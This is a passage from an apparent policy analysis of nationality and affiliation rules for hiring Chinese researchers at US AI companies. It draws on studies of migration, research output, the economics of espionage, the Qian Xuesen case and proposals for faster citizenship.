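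Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Invitations went out through Chinese-American professional associations and the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that recruiting this way probably exaggerates the fear. Thinking about leaving is also very different from leaving, and they say that very few had returned to China compared with the number who stayed.

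AI researchers who were already in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-educated researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Universities also kept hiring. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had become professors there after 2018. (A list of current professors leaves out everyone who has gone, so it says little about departures.)

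Tensions between the United States and China seem to have discouraged Chinese students from coming to America more than from staying there. *Building a Wall Around Science*, by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, used CVs and publication records to study how these tensions affected scientists. Students with Chinese names or backgrounds became 15% less likely to start an American doctorate, but only 4% less likely to stay after finishing one. The Carnegie Endowment says more Chinese researchers now stay in China, probably because jobs in its AI industry are easier to find and American visas are harder to get.

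### Lost research

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the NIH inquiries by comparing two groups of American life scientists. The first was 35,140 people who had written a paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had worked with foreigners elsewhere but not in China. They measured how each group's output changed after 2018 and subtracted one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

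Compared with the second group, scientists with past Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers, and citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The fall in citations may overstate the harm to the research itself. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China had begun to cite American work less often, so part of the fall may have occurred even where the papers were just as good.

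The pandemic probably does not explain the gap that Jia and colleagues found. It hit both groups, though China's long lockdowns could have hurt people with Chinese collaborators more. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and it was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China. Scientists moving to China do not explain the result either, since it held up in analyses that accounted for migration.

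Flynn and colleagues found a larger effect among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, whose productivity fell by 8% to 11%. These researchers were also 10% more likely to leave the country, meaning that 55 left for every 50 who would otherwise have done so. Researchers in China had no similar fall in productivity, which makes it less likely that a problem common to all Chinese scientists was responsible. Flynn and colleagues think that formal policies cannot explain all of this and that researchers were also reacting to perceived hostility.

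The evidence that scrutiny reduced research is better than the evidence that it caused a mass departure of scientists. All of this evidence concerns broad campaigns that worried scientists across the country. A company that kept Chinese nationals away from its model weights but let them do everything else would presumably frighten far fewer people, especially if it explained the rule. In the hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, that rule would affect 12 people, and a general ban would affect 600.

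### What a foreign researcher is worth

*Economic Benefits and Losses from Foreign STEM Talent in the United States* (Crane, Colvin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each foreign-born worker in science, technology, engineering or mathematics brings the country a net benefit of about $200,000 to $700,000 over three years. Crane and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, because the White House science office wanted to know whether foreign scientists and engineers bring the United States more than they cost it.

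The benefits Crane and colleagues counted include about $140,000 a year that the average worker in these fields adds to the economy, a further $12,000 to $14,000 from innovation, and the companies that immigrants start. They weighed these benefits against the cost of stolen trade secrets, which they estimated from a survey of businesses and the CSIS list of Chinese espionage cases. They rejected much larger estimates that treat a stolen technology as a total loss, because the owner can still use it and loses money only if someone else uses it to compete. They found that hacking was a more important route for theft than people inside the country.

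Crane and colleagues left out two large costs that they could not measure: harm to national security and the know-how that people legally take home. They did look at what China was willing to pay for that know-how. Judging by salaries under the Thousand Talents programmes, China valued a returning professional's American experience at about $110,000 a year, or $170,000 for someone who had spent more than five years in the United States.

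The benefit is also smaller if an American would otherwise have done the job, because the country then gains only the difference between the two workers' contributions. A top AI researcher may be very hard to replace, but an ordinary programmer is not.

If a stolen model costs $10 billion, as in the earlier examples, one theft would cancel the net benefit of between 14,000 and 50,000 foreign workers over three years. Nowrasteh's rate for people born in China is about one identified spy per 135,000 people over three years, so the country would still gain overall even if every one of those spies stole a whole model. If the true rate were ten times higher, it would lose overall. However, only the few people who can access a whole model could cause a $10 billion loss.

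### What a rival gains from spying

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured what the thief gained, rather than the victim's losses that Crane and colleagues had measured. They used records of the information that East Germany's foreign intelligence service received from informants between 1970 and 1989. They matched this information to industries and compared each industry's productivity in East and West Germany.

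The productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries about which East German spies had sent more information. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without industrial espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. Even with the spying, East Germany's economy fell far behind.

A small number of high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the gain, which suggests that a company should focus on protecting its few most valuable secrets. The gain was larger in industries where East Germany was already close to West German standards. If the same is true of AI, China would benefit more from a stolen technique than a country with a weaker industry would. But East Germany had little legal access to Western technology. Chinese developers can read published research and hire people with American experience, so espionage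 may add less to what they already know.

### Qian Xuesen and the people who go home

Opponents of exclusion often argue that it drives talent to rival countries, and their favourite example is Qian Xuesen. Qian came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. A year later the government revoked his security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Qian then tried to leave, but officials kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his military knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 they sent him to China, where he led the missile programme.

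The United States lost a brilliant engineer to China. It is harder to know how much difference he made, because the Soviet Union also gave China missiles and training until 1960. China would probably have built missiles without him, but later.

Qian was removed because officials suspected him of a tie to a political party, not because of a nationality rule, so his case shows the risk of affiliation screening on weak evidence. He also already knew a great deal when he was removed. Dismissing an engineer who has worked on a company's models for six years is much more dangerous than rejecting an applicant who has never seen its secrets. An engineer on a work visa who loses the job usually has about 60 days to find another or leave the country. A company that adopts a nationality rule would therefore be wise to move its existing staff to other work instead of dismissing them.

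Supporters of restrictions can reply that people also take knowledge home when nobody forces them out. One of the ten researchers in the Sheehan and Zhuang sample who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. US agencies accuse Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who worries most about researchers' tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which questions are worth studying.

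Whether exclusion helps or hurts China depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of Chinese researchers who would eventually go home if American employers hired them, and s the share who would work in China if American employers refused them. Let k be how much more useful a returning researcher is to China than one who never left. Exclusion gives China more talent if

s > r × k.

Suppose r, the share of researchers who return to China, is 10%, as in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and half of the researchers whom American employers rejected would work in China. Exclusion then helps China unless one returning researcher is worth more to it than five rejected researchers working there. That may be true of a founder like Yang, or of someone who has learned a frontier company's best techniques, but it seems unlikely for most people. However, the share who return may be higher over a whole career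 than over six years.

The calculation leaves out what the United States loses, and counting those losses would strengthen the case against a general ban. But China may depend less on any of these people than it used to. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. If China already has plenty of good researchers, each one the United States turns away adds less to China's research, and keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories would also do less to hold China back.

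### Faster citizenship

Some people in the industry would respond to the risk by giving foreign researchers US citizenship sooner. Dwoskin and colleagues report that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan called for this in April and described foreign staff as a "national strategic asset".

Her proposal would address some of the pressures on Chinese nationals, such as depending on a Chinese consulate for a passport or on an employer for a visa. Citizens can also apply for security clearances, so the government could investigate staff in the most sensitive roles using files that companies cannot see. At present, a Chinese researcher may wait years for a green card and then normally another five before applying for citizenship.

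Faster citizenship would not protect a researcher's parents in Wuhan, and it would exempt people from a nationality rule before anyone had learned much about them. Congress could reduce the second problem by requiring applicants for the faster route to go through something like a clearance investigation first. That would make the proposal more useful for security, though some researchers might prefer to wait for citizenship by the ordinary route.

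### Whether affiliation rules deter fewer people

An affiliation rule should exclude fewer talented researchers than a nationality rule, because a Chinese researcher with no ties to the state could still get the job. None of the studies above tests this. They measure what happened when visa rules, prosecutions, grant inquiries and political hostility all increased at about the same time, so they cannot show what either kind of rule would do alone.

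The closest evidence comes from the NIH inquiries, which concerned foreign ties rather than nationality but still seem to have done harm. Jia and colleagues grouped scientists by their past co-authors, and more than 70% of those with Chinese co-authors were not of Asian heritage. But Asian scientists in that group were harmed more than the others, which suggests that a rule about ties may frighten some people more than others, partly because of their background.

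How officials enforce a rule probably matters too. Of the 445 scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. An affiliation rule depends on such forms. An employer could reduce the loss of talent and research by saying exactly which ties it cares about and letting people correct mistakes without punishment. A nationality rule at least lets people know in advance whether it applies to them.

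Students may react differently to restrictions from people who already have jobs. A 22-year-old in Beijing choosing where to do a doctorate may avoid the United States if the best American companies will not hire Chinese nationals. Under an affiliation rule, she would have to guess whether her university or scholarship would count against her five years later. According to 凤凰网, Damien Ma wants the government to revoke Proclamation 10043, the restriction on Chinese graduate students' visas, because American progress in AI relies heavily on Chinese talent.

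Researchers could test the difference fairly cheaply. VoxChina's *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* describes an experiment in which 1,249 American officials, think-tank staff and scholars judged scientific collaborations that differed only in the foreign partner's country. A similar experiment could show Chinese doctoral students the same job with a nationality rule, an affiliation rule or uniform checks, and ask whether they would apply. Their answers would be more direct evidence than anyone has from the China Initiative, though they would not perfectly predict what the students would do.
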